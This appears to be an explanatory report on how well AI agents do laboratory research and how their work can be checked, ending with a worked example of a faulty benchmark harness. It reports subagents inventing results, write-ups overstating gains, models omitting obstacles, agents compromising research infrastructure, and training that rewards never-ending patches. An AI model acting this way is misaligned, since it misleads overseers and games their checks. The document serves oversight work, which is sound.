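OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), has the most detailed recent figures on agents doing this kind of work inside a laboratory. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The mix of tasks changed during the year, so part of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

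Coding agents' success varied widely by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) describes the other 75 percent of the inference and serving tasks as failures. But the estimates count only work completed without human help, so some of those tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in.

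The lower figure isn't necessarily more worrying. Serving code should give the same outputs as a slower, trusted version, so a team has a good chance of catching a faulty attempt by comparing the two. If an agent watching a training run wrongly reports that all is well, the team has nothing to compare the report with, and the run continues, perhaps for days.

For its September report, OpenAI had a model judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is sensible for measuring progress, but outcomes are more likely to be uncertain for research tasks with no clear right answer, so the results provide the least evidence about the work that is hardest to check.

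The amount of work also makes checking harder. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only checking would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent activity. Running time only roughly indicates how much there is to check, since an agent may spend hours waiting for an experiment to finish.

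Two studies from outside the laboratories gave agents whole research problems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to state their main research questions. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, and thousands of dollars for computing and model use, to answer each question and write a paper. The agents did all the engineering, including debugging and running experiments on graphics processors, without human help. Nine of 11 people surveyed about the experiment had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

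The original authors rejected both papers. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable, but the agents soon dropped them because of weak tests, many of which used artificial data or hand-picked examples. Reviews by other models identified many of the same weaknesses. The agents mostly responded by adding qualifications to their papers, when they needed to design better experiments.

The code itself was less concerning. Kirgis and colleagues read all the code the agents had committed and found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the results look better. In five cases, a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) invented or misreported a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check its helpers' work and caught all five. One agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in the shared code. This is an ordinary security mistake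 that an automatic scan should catch.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that agents had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. A repeat of one experiment, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had many of the same weaknesses, so the original software probably wasn't the main cause.

The other study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) from the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may partly explain its result. Two newer models that had already seen the human method did better, but still did not fully solve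 the task.

The write-ups overstated what the methods had achieved, which matters more for oversight than the low scores. A manager who read only the write-ups might have paid for a much larger training run using one of the methods. Agents in the first study tended to err the other way, retreating to negative results, so a team can't assume that agents always exaggerate and discount their claims accordingly. Someone has to rerun the main comparison with code the agent didn't write.

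A model can also mislead a team by leaving out problems it ran into. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

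A missing file often causes a visible failure in ordinary programming, but in an evaluation it may only change the score. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions in five files of 100, and the hardest file is missing. A model that would answer 80 percent of the other questions and 30 percent of the hard ones should score (320 + 30) / 500, or 70 percent. If the agent runs the remaining 400 questions and reports 80 percent without mentioning the missing file, its arithmetic is correct but the reported score is 10 points too high. A harness that reports a score only when it has exactly 500 results would prevent this error, even if the agent didn't mention the file.

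Checking may also limit how much time agents save. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study by Kirgis and colleagues, points out that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If people spend a fifth of a project's time checking results and agents do everything else 100 times faster, the whole project goes only about 4.8 times faster (1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 100)). Checking would then take 96 percent of the project's time, so a team in a hurry would be tempted to cut it first.

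### What laboratories say they do

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which describes the model's tests before release, Anthropic acknowledged that, under time pressure, it had used the model to debug the software that evaluated that same model and to analyse the results. The company noted that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, could influence its own evaluation this way, but it did not consider this a significant concern for Opus 4.6.

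Anthropic's earlier *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 might cause harm through the company's own work, including its code and research. Anthropic judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed. The models and the amount of work they do have changed greatly since then, so the judgement does not apply in late 2026.

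People still make some decisions in routine work. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Such approvals help only if the person has evidence other than the agent's own report.

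On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened the environments and expanded its monitoring. In August it further restricted its Astra model, and the computing used for Astra-class models fell by another 59 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the computing this freed. Restricting one model can therefore shift research to others, and the code for that research also needs checking.

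In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. These are modelled on safety cases, the organised arguments with evidence that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use to justify dangerous systems. OpenAI says it is building towards safety cases. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* listed safeguards that include running models in sandboxes, which restrict what the models can access, and closely monitoring their behaviour inside the company.

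In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable. The wait, which Anthropic calls an experiment, gives people time to study a model before it helps to build its successors, but what the model writes afterwards needs just as much checking. The rule may also not cover work on safety evaluations.

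Most of these measures limit the damage an agent could do or check for signs of bad behaviour. They would not have caught the averaging mistake in Transformers, which people made without bad intentions and which required no forbidden access. A laboratory also has to test the calculations themselves, starting with the harness, because the harness's scores influence most other decisions.

### A harness that counts timeouts as passes

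Suppose an agent writes a harness for a benchmark of 500 coding tasks. For each task, the harness applies the model's patch, runs the tests for up to 30 minutes, and records a pass if the list of failed tests is empty:

```
failures = []
try:
    failures = run_tests(patch, limit_minutes=30)
except Timeout:
    log("tests timed out")
passed = (failures == [])
```

When the tests run out of time, the list is still empty, so the last line records a pass. Each line looks reasonable on its own. Starting with an empty list is common practice, and the agent's timeout handling keeps one slow task from stopping the whole evaluation.

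The table shows the effect on two imaginary models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 300 | 320 |
| Failed at least one test | 140 | 165 |
| Timed out | 60 | 15 |
| Reported score | 360 (72%) | 335 (67%) |
| Correct score | 300 (60%) | 320 (64%) |

The harness ranks the worse model first. Both scores look plausible, and each model's reported passes and failures add up to 500, so checking the totals won't reveal the mistake.

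The error does more harm if developers also use the harness as a reward function. A patch that makes the program run forever then earns full marks, so training makes the model more likely to write such patches. Suppose that after more training Model A passes 280 tasks, fails 20 and times out on 200. Its reported score rises from 72 to 96 percent, while its correct score falls from 60 to 56 percent.

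The check is to run the harness on patches whose correct scores the team already knows:

| Patch submitted for every task | Correct score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' own fix | 500 | 500 |
| No change to the code | 0 | 0 |
| A change that makes the program run forever | 0 | 500 |

The faulty harness passes the obvious checks in the first two rows, and only the third check exposes the mistake. That check needs just a single task with a time limit of a few seconds, rather than all 500 tasks, and it doesn't need a language model. The team should also submit patches that cause other unusual outcomes, such as a crash before the first test starts or a full disk, and rerun these checks whenever anyone changes the harness.

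To repair the harness, the agent could mark each task "not passed" at the start and change that only after every expected test has passed. It should also record timeouts separately, because some may come from an overloaded machine instead of a bad patch. If the team reruns Model A's 60 timeouts on a machine that isn't overloaded and 10 of them pass, the correct score is 310. The team should also rerun Model B's timeouts this way, or the comparison will be unfair again.

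The team then has to correct every earlier result that came from the harness. The harness logged each timeout, so the team can find the affected tasks without rerunning all 500. If it had saved only the final scores, the team would have to repeat every evaluation, including those of models it may no longer have.
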